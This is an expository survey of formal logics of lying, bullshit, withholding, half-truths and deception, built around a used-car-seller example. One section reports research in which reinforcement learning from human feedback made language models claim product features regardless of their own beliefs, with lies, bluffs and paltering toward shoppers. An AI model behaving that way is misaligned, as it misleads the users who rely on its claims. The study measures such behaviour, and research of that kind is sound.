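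Defenders of the intention to deceive have several replies, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jörg Meibauer argues that the witness and the student do intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey weakens the requirement to an intention to be deceptive, which includes concealing information. On her view, withholding a confession may be enough to make the student a liar, though Fallis disputes this. Others deny that the speakers are asserting anything. Leland argues that the witness's words lack the force of assertion because of the threat of death, and Keiser makes a similar objection to Sorensen's examples. These replies conflict, since Meibauer and Lackey count both the student and the witness as liars, while Leland denies that the witness is lying.

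Mahon also argues that the student isn't lying by Carson's own definition. Carson holds that it makes no sense to guarantee something that one is not inviting others to believe, and he concludes that two cynical negotiators who expect each other to misstate their prices are not lying. But the student knows that the dean knows the truth, so by the same reasoning he guarantees nothing either.

Carson objects that, on Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who he knows distrust him. He calls this result unacceptable, and Mahon thinks that Carson's definition has it too. Whether BIC has it depends on whether it includes the principle that nobody intends what she believes impossible, which was missing in the case of the crime boss. Suppose everyone in town knows the seller is a crook, and she is sure that b will believe neither that the car is sound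 nor that she thinks so. As BIC stands, she can still intend to convince him, and she lies if she has that intention. If the principle is added, she cannot lie to b about the car in either of BIC's senses.

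## Bluffing, bullshit, withholding and half-truths

Suppose the seller took the car in part exchange this morning and knows nothing about its past. She tells b that it has never been in an accident. She does not believe p, so she is not sincere, and she does not believe ¬p, so she is not lying either. Sakama and colleagues call this bullshit:

BS_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

Van Ditmarsch uses the same two belief conditions for what he calls a bluffing announcement. He considered using only ¬B_a σ, which fits the ordinary idea of feigning a belief, but then every lie would be a bluff, because anyone who believes ¬σ also fails to believe σ. He kept lies and bluffs separate because, under the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational norms, saying what one believes false is worse than, or at least different from, saying what one merely doesn't believe. O'Neill's formula for "talking through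 your hat", C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ, does include lies.

### Truthful statements, lies and bluffs

A speaker a who states σ is truthful if she believes σ, lies if she believes ¬σ and bluffs if she has no opinion. Principle D rules out believing both σ and ¬σ, so every statement falls into exactly one of these categories. The same division works for speakers who want to convince the hearer. Sakama and colleagues define intentional bullshit, I-BS_ab(σ), as BS_ab(σ) ∧ I_a B_b σ. They prove that anyone who communicates σ and intends b to believe it is communicating sincerely, lying or bullshitting intentionally.

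Their example of bullshit without this intention is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good buy. He doesn't care whether the client believes they are, as long as she believes his advice is based on expertise. A salesperson on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about needs the customer to believe him, so his bullshit is intentional.

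The consultant may still be lying about what he believes. Speech-act theorists often assume that whoever communicates σ also communicates a belief in σ. If so, the consultant, like the crime boss, satisfies LIE_ab(B_a σ) as long as he intends the client to think that he believes his own advice. Anyone who bluffs and wants to seem sincere is then lying about her own beliefs.

A conjunction of two bluffs can also be a lie. For example, a seller who says that the engine and the gearbox are both original may be lying about the conjunction but only bluffing about each part.

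In BIC, nobody can bullshit about her own beliefs. If a neither believed B_a σ nor believed ¬B_a σ, then by principle 4 she would not believe σ, and by principle 5 she would believe ¬B_a σ, which is a contradiction. This result depends on the assumption that agents always know what they believe. A real seller can say "I've always thought this was a lovely car" with no idea whether she has.

### Ignorance and indifference

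The term "bullshit" comes from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1988), which distinguishes it from lying. A liar has to think she knows the truth, because she is trying to lead someone away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care about the truth, and Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude "alethic indifference".

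The formula BS_ab(σ) instead describes having no opinion. The two often occur together, and Frankfurt thought that people inevitably produce bullshit when they have to talk about things they know too little about. But each can occur without the other.

Suppose a seller has read a car's papers, phoned the previous owner and concluded that the car has very probably never been in an accident. She still considers an accident possible, so in a possible-worlds model she doesn't believe p, that the car has never been in an accident. If she tells b that p, her statement counts as bullshit under BIC, even though she checked the facts carefully. She should have added "as far as I can tell", but she was overconfident, not indifferent to the truth.

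Suppose another seller tells every customer, about every car on the lot, that it has never been in an accident. She happens to have seen this car's records and believes that it has never been in one, so in BIC she is sincere. If she had seen records of a crash, she would have said the same thing, and in BIC she would have been a liar. Frankfurt's description fits her well in both cases. She differs from an honest seller in what she would have said if she had believed something else, and BIC has no operator for expressing that.

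Sakama and colleagues say they follow Frankfurt, and mention one critic, G. A. Cohen, who held that a person who cares about the truth can also produce bullshit. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) raises a different objection, that the prominent philosophical accounts miss "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as a graph that is literally accurate but presents its data deceptively. The person who draws such a graph believes what it shows, so BS does not apply to her, though the formula for half-truths might.

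Frankfurt also distinguished bullshit from bluffing. He thought that bluffing, like lying, typically aims to convey something false, whereas bullshit need not be false. His sense of "bluffing" fits ordinary usage better than van Ditmarsch's does. A poker player who raises on a bad hand is bluffing, but she knows that her hand is bad, so in the logic of announcements she is closer to a liar.

### A game in which lying pays

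*On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) presents a simplified version of Liar's Dice in which it makes a measurable difference whether a player knows the truth or is guessing. The game uses a coin instead of dice. Two players stake one euro each, a on heads and b on tails. Player a tosses the coin and looks at it without showing b. If she announces tails, she loses her euro and the round ends. If she announces heads, she adds a euro to the stake, and b must either pass, which gives her the stake, or add a euro and challenge her. After a challenge, a wins if the coin shows heads, and b wins if it shows tails.

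So a wins 1 euro if she announces heads and b passes. If he challenges, she wins 2 when the coin shows heads and loses 2 when it shows tails. Her average winnings in euros are:

| a's strategy | b passes | b challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Always announce heads | 1 | 0 |
| Announce what she saw | 0 | 1/2 |
| Announce the opposite of what she saw | 0 | −3/2 |
| Always announce tails | −1 | −1 |

The last two strategies are worse than always announcing heads, whatever b does, so a should only use the first two. If she uses only one of them, b can hold her average payoff to 0. If she always announces heads, b can always challenge, and if she is always honest, b can pass whenever she announces heads.

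Her best plan is to mix the two so that she averages the same whether b passes or challenges. Suppose she uses "always heads" in a fraction x of the rounds and honesty in the rest. She averages x if b passes and (1 − x)/2 if he challenges, and these are equal when x = 1/3. She then always announces heads when she sees heads, and lies about one third of the tails. By similar reasoning, b should pass one third of the time and challenge otherwise. With both playing this way, a wins 1/3 of a euro per round on average.

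Since tails comes up half the time, a lies in one round out of six. When she announces heads, the announcement is true three times out of four, so b loses 1 euro on average whether he challenges or passes.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that honest play would earn a only 1/6 of a euro against this opponent, but by their own table she would earn 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as by lying. Honesty costs her nothing while b keeps challenging at that rate, but she loses out once he notices that she never lies and stops challenging.

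They also consider a version in which a cannot look at the coin. Any announcement she makes is then a bluff in the logical sense, since she has no belief about the toss. She should always announce heads, b should always challenge, and the game becomes pure chance, worth 0 to both players. Seeing the coin and being free to lie about it therefore help a only in combination.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues conclude that a's false announcements are not lies, because both players know that the rules allow any announcement and so nobody is misled. In their logical model, b considers heads and tails equally likely after hearing "heads", but by the game-theoretic analysis he should think heads three times as likely as tails. They point out this mismatch, call the logical analysis too crude, and propose adding probabilities. Probabilities would also help with the careful seller, who is nearly certain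 of p but whom BIC treats as if she had no idea whether p is true.

### Withholding information

A seller who knows about the crash can also keep quiet. Sakama and colleagues say that a withholds σ from b when she believes σ, does not communicate it, and intends that b not believe it:

WI_ab(σ) = ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

In the car sale, σ is ¬p, "this car has been in an accident". The intention clause excludes a seller who forgets to mention the accident or who doesn't mention it because she assumes b has read the inspection report.

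Thomas Carson distinguishes withholding information, which is failing to offer it, from concealing it, which is acting to prevent others from finding out. The seller who resprays the dented door is concealing information. If she keeps quiet, she also satisfies WI, because the formula covers only what she communicates, believes and intends. Carson adds that withholding is wrong when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide the information. A householder who won't tell a burglar where the valuables are satisfies WI and does nothing wrong. WI does not distinguish her from a seller whom the law requires to disclose accidents, because BIC cannot represent obligations.

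Anyone who lies about σ also withholds ¬σ. Suppose LIE_ab(σ) holds, so that C_ab σ, B_a ¬σ and I_a B_b σ are all true. The three parts of WI_ab(¬σ) follow:

1. ¬C_ab ¬σ, because by principle D for communication nobody communicates both σ and ¬σ.
2. B_a ¬σ, which is already part of the lie.
3. I_a ¬B_b ¬σ. By principle D for belief, if b believes σ then he does not believe ¬σ. Since a intends the first, she also intends what follows from it.

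The third step requires the intention to convince, which the crime boss lacks when he lies to the undercover agent. But he still withholds something. He intends the agent to believe that the boss believes σ, so by the same reasoning he intends the agent not to believe that the boss believes ¬σ. Sakama and colleagues allow for a version of WI with this intention.

Withholding for a purpose is harder to define. Their formula for withholding σ with the objective φ is:

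O-WI_ab(σ, φ) = I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a(¬B_b σ → B_b φ) ∧ WI_ab(σ)

Let σ be "this car has been in an accident" and φ "this car is worth the asking price". The third part means that a believes b will think the car is worth the price if he does not believe it was in an accident. Suppose she is sure that b has heard nothing about an accident. Then she believes ¬B_b σ, so she also believes B_b φ, which the second part rules out. So O-WI can hold only if a thinks b may already believe what she is withholding. It excludes the most ordinary case of withholding, in which a knows that b has no idea.

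### Half-truths

In a half-truth the speaker says something she believes, expecting the hearer to infer something she thinks is false. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, John tells his girlfriend Mary that he has a permanent position at a company. She will conclude that he has a stable income and agree to marry him. John knows the company is close to bankruptcy but doesn't mention it.

For the car, let σ be "it passed its inspection last week", which is true, and let δ be the false conclusion, here p. The definition is:

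HT_ab(σ, δ) = I-SINC_ab(σ) ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

I-SINC_ab(σ) stands for intentional sincere communication, so the seller believes the car passed, tells b so and wants him to believe it. She doesn't think b already believes p, but she thinks he takes a passed inspection to mean there was no accident. She believes there was one, doesn't tell him, and intends him to believe p. Everyone who tells a half-truth also withholds something, since HT_ab(σ, δ) implies WI_ab(¬δ) by the same reasoning as for lies.

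Sakama and colleagues remark that a half-truth can use a tautology, a sentence true in every possible world, but their own definition rules this out. If ⊤ is a tautology, ⊤ → δ is true in exactly the worlds where δ is true, so B_a B_b(⊤ → δ) is equivalent to B_a B_b δ. HT_ab(⊤, δ) requires both B_a B_b(⊤ → δ) and ¬B_a B_b δ, so no speaker can satisfy it.

The same argument rules out any σ that a thinks b already believes. If she believes that he accepts both σ and σ → δ, she must believe that he accepts δ, which the definition does not allow. Yet people often mislead by pointing out what the hearer can see for himself. The seller walks round the car with b and says, "As you can see, there isn't a scratch on it." He learns nothing new about the paint, but he takes the remark as reassurance about the car's history. Her choice to mention the paint misleads him, and HT does not represent that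 choice.

They also deny, sensibly, that the conjunction of two half-truths is always a half-truth. Two true statements may each suggest that the car has never been in an accident without suggesting it together. "It passed its inspection last week" is reassuring, and so is "it has a brand-new front end", if b thinks of a careful owner, but together they might make him wonder what happened to the old front end. Under the definition, however, two half-truths with the same δ always make a third. HT uses the ordinary conditional of propositional logic, so if b believes λ → δ, he also believes (λ ∧ σ) → δ for any σ, and the other conditions in HT combine without difficulty. To represent b's second thoughts, the definition would need a conditional that further information can defeat. The ordinary conditional also caused the trouble with the seller who claims that the car once belonged to the Pope.

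### The categories compared

Sakama and colleagues collect their results in a table that compares the four kinds of dishonesty with sincere communication. The version below includes only the rows that distinguish the categories. Its half-truth entries for tautologies and conjunction differ from theirs, for the reasons just given.

| | Sincere | Lie | Bullshit | Withholding | Half-truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
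| The speaker makes a statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| She believes σ | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| She believes ¬σ | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| σ can be a tautology | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| σ can be about her own beliefs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two acts always combine by conjunction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rationally balanced agent can do it to herself | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

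In every column, a speaker who performs the act believes that she is performing it. Rational balance is the assumption that nobody intends to stop believing what she believes. The last row shows that bullshit is the only kind of dishonesty an agent can practise on herself under this assumption. Someone with no opinion about σ has no belief to give up, so she can talk herself into believing σ.

### Which kind of dishonesty to prefer

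Grice's maxims for conversation include not saying what one believes false, not saying what one lacks evidence for, and being as informative as the exchange requires. Lies break the first of these, bullshit breaks the second, and withholding and half-truths break the third. Sakama and colleagues propose maxims for people who are going to be dishonest anyway. Three concern quantity: lie, bullshit and withhold no more than the objective requires. The other three rank the methods:

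- never lie if bullshit would achieve the objective;
- never lie or bullshit if withholding would;
- never lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would.

A speaker who follows them lies only when the other three methods would fail. The reasons are partly moral and partly prudential. A liar intentionally plants a belief she thinks is false, whereas a bullshitter does not know whether the belief she plants is false, and someone who withholds adds no false statement. Smaller deceptions are also easier to keep up and bring milder punishment. The ranking is also supposed to help hearers. A lawyer may be willing to mislead by omission but not to lie, so hearers who catch him in a half-truth still have some reason to trust his direct statements. An agent caught lying deserves no trust.

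The formulas meant to express these maxims do not constrain anybody. The one for preferring bullshit to lies is

B_a(O-LIE_ab(λ, φ) → B_b φ) ∧ B_a(O-BS_ab(λ, φ) → B_b φ) → ¬O-LIE_ab(λ, φ)

where O-BS is bullshit with an objective. The intended reading is that if a thinks a lie would work, and thinks bullshit would work too, then she doesn't lie. Suppose that she does lie with the objective φ. O-LIE consists entirely of her own beliefs, intentions and communication, and she is always right about those, so she believes that she is telling this lie. If the first part of the formula is true as well, she must believe B_b φ. But O-LIE requires that she doesn't believe it. So the first part alone implies that she isn't lying, and the part about bullshit makes no difference. The formula is a theorem of BIC, true of the most reckless liar. All nine of their formulas for the maxims have this structure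 and the same defect. The maxims concern what the hearer would believe after the lie, and BIC describes a single moment.

The defect is in the formulas, and the maxims still make sense as advice in plain English. Many people would reject the advice too, because they think misleading someone with truths is no better than lying to him. The formal definitions help to locate the disagreement. Suppose one car seller says "it has never been in an accident" and another says "it passed its inspection last week". Each believes ¬p, keeps it from b and intends him to believe p. If they succeed, b has the same false belief and pays the same price for the same damaged car. The sellers differ only in that the first communicates p.

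A defender of the ranking has to explain why that matters so much. One answer is that b drew the conclusion himself, and could have asked directly whether the car had ever crashed. Another is that lying does wider damage. After a half-truth, b can no longer trust what the seller implies, but he can still rely on what she says, whereas after a lie he can rely on neither. I think the second answer is better, but it supports less than the maxims claim. It explains why b should be warier of a known liar without showing that the misleading seller has wronged him any less. A half-truth is also harder to detect and to prove, which gives a seller a prudential reason to prefer it and a buyer a reason to fear it more.

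### Measuring indifference in language models

BIC describes one speaker at one moment, which is why it cannot represent indifference. A measure that covers many statements by the same speaker can do better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, built one for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. For each of many statements they recorded two numbers. One is the model's belief, a probability between 0 and 1, which they took from the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the statement. The other is its claim, which is 1 if it told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it told him it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

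BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim across the statements. An honest model claims what it believes, so r is near 1 and the index is near 0. A model that systematically says the opposite of what it believes has r near −1, and its index is also near 0. Only a model whose claims don't depend on its beliefs gets an index near 1. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars and truth-tellers both respond to the facts and bullshitters don't.

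In the main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a product with a particular feature. The researchers varied what they told the model about the cheapest product: that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing about it either way. They then compared two versions of the model, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of training that rewards answers people rate highly. In this case the training aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction. The figures for the model Llama-3-8b are the percentages of conversations in which it claimed that the product had the feature:

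| What the model had been told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

If the model believes what it has been told and nothing more, the three rows correspond to truthful statements, bluffs and lies. Training greatly increased both bluffs and lies, and bluffs slightly more. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than its claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, and although the experiment shows what one kind of training can do, it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is in current assistants.

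The index measures whether claims vary with beliefs, and indifference to the truth is only one reason why they might not. The seller who says that every car is sound counts as indifferent because her claims don't depend on her beliefs. (Strictly, r is undefined for someone who never makes the opposite claim, but a rare exception would fix that.) Another seller might study every car's records and tell customers that the crashed ones are sound because she is determined to hide the crashes. If her beliefs and claims are the same as the first seller's, she gets the same score. Yet she pays close attention to the truth, and Frankfurt would call her a liar.

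The index is also harder to interpret when beliefs vary little. In a further test with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues used only scenarios with unfavourable information about the product, and found scores of 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum. If the models' beliefs hardly differed between these scenarios, noise in measuring them would tend to weaken any correlation with the claims, so the high scores are less surprising. The reported correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, also don't match the scores, since they would give 0.52 and 0.87. Moving the decimal point one place gives −0.048 and −0.013, which match the scores and would also fit the lack of statistical significance that they report.

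Researchers also dispute whether a model can be a bullshitter. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu locate the bullshit in the designers' intentions, because they deny that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues reply that they need only an "effective belief", the way the model internally represents reality, and an "effective intent", the outcomes it prioritises. *The Polite Liar* (2025) requires no agent. It treats Frankfurt's indifference as a feature of the process that produces a text, so any process rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy yields "bullshit without bullshitter". On that reading, B_a has no agent to apply to, so BS_ab cannot classify the output.

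Liang and colleagues also used another language model to sort the models' answers into kinds of misleading talk. In one scenario, they told GPT-4o-mini to sell a used car that had engine misfires and had been in a few minor accidents, and a customer asked about the car. The model disclosed both problems, so it neither lied about them nor withheld them. But it also called the car's past a "minor cosmetic history" and suggested that the misfires might be an easy fix for someone handy. Nothing it had been told supported either remark, and both count as bullshit in BIC if the model had no view about whether they were true.

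Their category of paltering, or misleading with literally true statements, is close to HT. Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of talk reduced the value that users got from their purchases. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims did similar harm, with coefficients of −0.49 and −0.58. Afterwards paltering was by far the most harmful, at −0.89, compared with −0.53 for unverified claims. Unverified claims are roughly BIC's bullshit, so in this setting half-truths hurt buyers more than bullshit did after RLHF, the reverse of the order in the maxims. The evidence is limited because human raters often disagreed about which answers were bullshit, although the judge model usually matched the majority, and because the regression has no separate category for outright lies.

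## Deception as an effect on the hearer

Suppose the seller tells b that the car has never been in an accident, but b notices new welds and doesn't believe her. She has lied to him but not deceived him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, so an act that fails to produce the belief is only attempted deception. Whether a satisfies LIE_ab(σ) depends on what she says, believes and intends, while whether she deceives b also depends on what b believes and how he came to believe it.

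In other ways deceiving requires less than lying. It doesn't require a statement, since a can respray the dented door and let b look at it. A truthful statement can also deceive. Pavel, knowing that Trofim distrusts him, truthfully says that he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim concludes that Pavel is going to Minsk. Deception therefore can't be defined simply by adding B_b σ to LIE.

A formal definition of deception also has to express causation, which the operators of BIC cannot do. The formula C_ab p ∧ B_b p is true when b believes p because a said so, but also when b's brother convinced him last week and a's words made no difference. Some philosophers further require that the deceiver cause the belief by providing evidence. On their view, Andrew deceives Ben if he convinces him that there are vampires in England by writing a book that purports to prove it, but not if he causes the same belief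 by operating on Ben's brain.

### A definition without an act

O'Neill defined deception as

DEC_ab(σ) = I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ

The formula holds when the speaker intends b to believe σ and believes σ is false, and b believes σ. It does not require her to have done anything. Suppose b's brother has inspected the wrong car and told b that this one is sound. The seller, who knows about the crash, is dialling b's number to lie to him. All three conditions hold before b picks up the phone, so by this formula she has already deceived him. Sakama and colleagues call this consequence "rather odd".

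The formula also gives the wrong result when the lie is true by luck. The seller who mixed up the papers believes that a sound car has crashed. She tells b that it hasn't, and he believes her. DEC holds, but b's belief about the car is true.

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked O'Neill's formula and several others against conditions from the philosophical literature. Under these conditions, a deceiver must disbelieve the proposition, intend to deceive, direct the deception at someone, provide evidence and succeed, but need not make a statement. None of the formulas for deception met every condition. Heidenreich rightly faults O'Neill's for omitting evidence, but this criticism is too mild, because the formula includes no act that could provide evidence.

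Georg Meggle's definition from 2000 does contain an act. In it, m is whatever a communicates to b:

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a(C_ab m → B_b p) ∧ (C_ab m → B_b p)

Heidenreich finds all five conditions in Meggle's definition and objects only that it requires a statement. On this reading the last part, the success condition, means that communicating m causes b to believe p. If the arrow is the ordinary conditional, it adds much less. Given that a communicates m, the conditional C_ab m → B_b p is true exactly when b believes p, whatever his reasons. Suppose the seller knows that b's brother has already convinced him of p, and she wants him to stay convinced. She remarks that it is a fine morning. She satisfies every part of the definition, so by Meggle's formula she has deceived b about the accident, although her remark did not cause his belief.

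### Bringing it about

Firozabadi, Tan and Lee studied deception as part of their work on trade fraud. They describe fraud as an agent violating an obligation and deceiving another agent into thinking that she has fulfilled it. A seller commits fraud in this sense if she is obliged to supply a roadworthy car, supplies a wreck, and gets the buyer to believe that she has met her obligation.

They used two operators for action. E_a φ means that a brings it about that φ, and it implies φ. H_a φ means that a attempts to bring it about that φ, and it doesn't imply φ. Their definitions of deception are

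- B_a ¬σ ∧ E_a B_b σ, for a deceiver who believes that σ is false;
- ¬B_a σ ∧ E_a B_b σ, for one who merely doesn't believe it.

Replacing E_a with H_a gives the corresponding attempts. The weaker definition covers everything the stronger one does, as well as bluffs, which some philosophers want to include. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her.

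Firozabadi and colleagues call an agent deceptive even if the attempt fails, whereas Sakama and colleagues call this only attempted deception. The difference matters little for the trade procedures that Firozabadi and colleagues study, because a designer wants to stop forged documents whether or not a clerk spots them.

E_a removes the fault in O'Neill's formula. Since b's brother brought about b's belief, E_a B_b p is false of a seller who is still dialling. The formula with E_a also covers the resprayed door, because it does not restrict the means. But for the same reason it counts the brain operation as deception, and because E_a expresses agency without intention, it counts accidents too. If the seller absent-mindedly leaves another car's service record on the passenger seat and b reads it, she may well have brought about his belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan accept that people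 can deceive unintentionally, but many other philosophers say that such a person only misleads. A logic with an intention operator can accommodate the second view by adding I_a B_b σ.

Firozabadi and Andrew Jones later specified the means of producing the belief with the formula ¬B_a σ ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b σ). Here a does not believe σ but makes b believe it by bringing about Δ, where Δ means that a document or piece of information has reached b. They offered this as a definition of lying, but Sakama and colleagues reject it because lying doesn't require success. It works better as a definition of deceiving, since it includes an effect on the hearer, the agent who causes it and the kind of evidence used.

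Jones and Firozabadi (2001) tried to say why the evidence convinces b:

¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ (((E_a m ⇒_s O p) ∧ B_b E_a m) → B_b p)

Here O p means that p ought to be the case, and ⇒_s means "counts as, under the conventions of s". Let m mean that the car has an inspection certificate. The seller gets b to believe that she has obtained one. In the car trade, obtaining a certificate counts as a guarantee that p, so b believes p.

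Heidenreich says this formula includes success, but it implies success only where the convention exists. Suppose the seller gets b to believe that she has fed her cat. Feeding a cat doesn't count as a guarantee of anything about cars, so the "if" part of the last conditional is false and the conditional is true. By the formula, she has deceived b about the accident, although he still has no opinion on it. Adding the convention as a separate condition, outside the conditional, would fix this.

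### Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds

All of these definitions concentrate on someone who acquires a belief. In 1977 Chisholm and Feehan distinguished eight ways to deceive, according to what happens to the hearer's beliefs and whether the deceiver contributes to it (commission) or allows it (omission). In the car sale, p is false and a knows it:

| Result for b | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
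| He acquires the false belief p | She tells him p and he believes her | Another customer tells him p and she keeps quiet |
| He continues to believe p | He is about to phone the previous owner, and she says the owner has emigrated | He says he is glad it has never been hit, and she doesn't correct him |
| He loses the true belief ¬p | She talks him out of what he had heard about the crash | He starts to confuse this car with another, and she lets him |
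| He doesn't acquire the true belief ¬p | She hides the inspection report | She lets him buy without asking about accidents |

The top two rows are positive deception and the bottom two are negative. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, formalised the scheme in a logic of action and belief that Ingmar Pörn and others had developed. Besides E_a, they use F_a φ, "a lets it be the case that φ", for a state that a allows to continue. As Heidenreich presents the formulas, each starts from one of two situations:

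- B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p, where she tells b something she believes false;
- B_a ¬p ∧ ¬C_ab ¬p, where she doesn't tell him what she believes true.

An arrow leads from each situation to one of four results, E_a B_b p, F_a B_b p, E_a ¬B_b ¬p or F_a ¬B_b ¬p, which correspond to the four rows of the table. Each formula also has a version with the intention I_a B_b p.

However, the formulas divide the columns by whether someone speaks, rather than by Chisholm and Feehan's distinction between contributing and allowing. The formulas group a seller who hides the report with sellers who merely keep quiet, because she says nothing even though she acts.

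The arrow cannot be the ordinary conditional, because an honest seller who believes p makes the "if" part of all eight formulas false and would therefore satisfy them all. Sakama and Caminada describe deception as reasoning about causation that is "inherently nonmonotonic", meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion. If the seller lied, one would normally conclude that b now believes her, but withdraw that conclusion on learning that he is a mechanic.

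For the buyer who already believed p, the scheme improves on E_a alone, because F_a B_b p covers a belief that continues. But F_a doesn't distinguish between two sellers who each lie to such a buyer. One tells her buyer that the previous owner has emigrated, which prevents a phone call that would have changed his mind. The other lies to a buyer whose brother has convinced him so firmly that nothing she says affects his belief. Chisholm and Feehan's account does distinguish them, because it requires that "but for the act" the victim would have given up the belief.

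Lies that happen to be true are a bigger problem here than they were for O'Neill, because none of the formulas requires p to be false. Suppose the car has never crashed, but the seller has mixed up its papers and thinks it has, and b has heard a false rumour of a crash. She tells b that there was no crash, thinking that she is lying, and he stops believing the rumour. This satisfies the formula for causing someone to lose a true belief, although the belief he lost was false.

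Mahon doubts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that negative deception is deception. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, whereas someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and on this view only causing a mistaken belief is deception. In terms of belief operators, when p is false, both an ignorant and a mistaken buyer satisfy ¬B_b ¬p, but only the mistaken one satisfies B_b p.

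Mahon's objection seems right, at least for omissions. If negative deception doesn't require an intention, a neighbour who knows about the crash and never mentions it to b has deceived him, provided that she could have told him. Adding the intention I_a B_b p excludes the neighbour. But it still counts a seller as deceiving b if she wanted him to believe p, kept quiet, and left him with no opinion. "Attempted deception" describes her case better, because b never came to believe p.

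### Belief as a consequence of a lie

Sakama and colleagues build deception on their definitions of dishonesty. They add an arrow for consequence, φ ⇒ ψ, which implies that both φ and ψ are true. It holds at a world when ψ is true in every φ-world that the logic selects for that world. Deception is then a dishonest act with the right consequence:

| Deception by | Definition |
|---|---|
| Lying | LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ |
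| Bullshit | I-BS_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ |
| Withholding | WI_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b ¬σ |
| Half-truth | HT_ab(σ, δ) ⇒ B_b δ |

A lie fails to deceive when LIE_ab(σ) is true but LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ is not. This includes a lie to the mechanic, who doesn't believe σ, and should also include a lie to someone who believes σ for unrelated reasons. Since liars in this account always intend to convince, every lie either succeeds or fails as a deception. Thomas Carson recognises a third possibility, a lie told with no attempt to deceive, such as the cheating student's denial to the dean.

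These definitions include an act and a causal link, but they do not require b's belief to be false. Sakama and colleagues introduce deception as causing someone to have a false belief, yet LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ can hold when σ is true. If the guards in *The Wall* believe Pablo and go to the cemetery, then by this definition he has deceived them about where Ramon is, even though they find Ramon there. Adding ¬σ as a condition would correct this, though Pablo would still have deceived them about what he believed.

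Sakama and colleagues deliberately place no condition on what b believed beforehand. If he already believed σ, they say, the lie helps cause him to keep believing it. That fits the story about the emigrated owner. For the buyer whose brother has settled the matter, the arrow holds if b believes p in all of the selected worlds where a lies, even though he would have believed p without the lie. This is a gap in the clause they state but perhaps not in the full logic, since they refer readers elsewhere for the arrow's formal properties.

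Requiring that b would not have believed p if a hadn't lied excludes lies that made no difference, but it also excludes some cases of deception. If a's business partner was standing by to tell b the same lie, b would have believed p anyway, yet a is the one who deceived him. A causal definition of deception faces this problem because accounts of causation in general do. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* also uses causal models, specifically structural causal games, to define deception for machine learning systems.

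Sakama and colleagues sum up deception as a dishonest act that makes the hearer's beliefs conform to the speaker's intention, but this summary conflicts with the definition in the table when a speaker withholds information. A seller who withholds news of the crash intends only that b not believe there was one. If b still has no opinion, the seller has succeeded, and the act fits the summary. It doesn't meet the definition, which requires b to believe that there was no crash. Only the definition is consistent with Mahon's view that keeping someone ignorant isn't deceiving them.

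Because the table starts from four kinds of dishonesty, it also misses deceptions outside them. Pavel doesn't tell a half-truth in the sense of HT, since he doesn't intend Trofim to believe what he says. The seller who resprays the door and keeps quiet is withholding information, but the paint convinces b, and her silence alone might not have. The formula E_a B_b σ covers both cases.

### Adding time and truth

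*A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (Sakama 2017) encodes causal relations between utterances, agents' beliefs and the truth values of sentences. It classifies an utterance separately by whether it is true and by whether the speaker believes it, so a lie that happens to be true forms its own category.

He later applied causal relations of this kind to deception and indexed beliefs by time, which the consequence definitions had not done. If B_b^t p means that b believes p at time t, then ¬B_b^t p and B_b^{t+1} p hold for a buyer who acquires the belief, while B_b^t p and B_b^{t+1} p hold for one who keeps it. Deception again means causing a false belief. If the definitions keep that requirement, Pablo doesn't deceive the guards about the cemetery, because the belief he causes is true.

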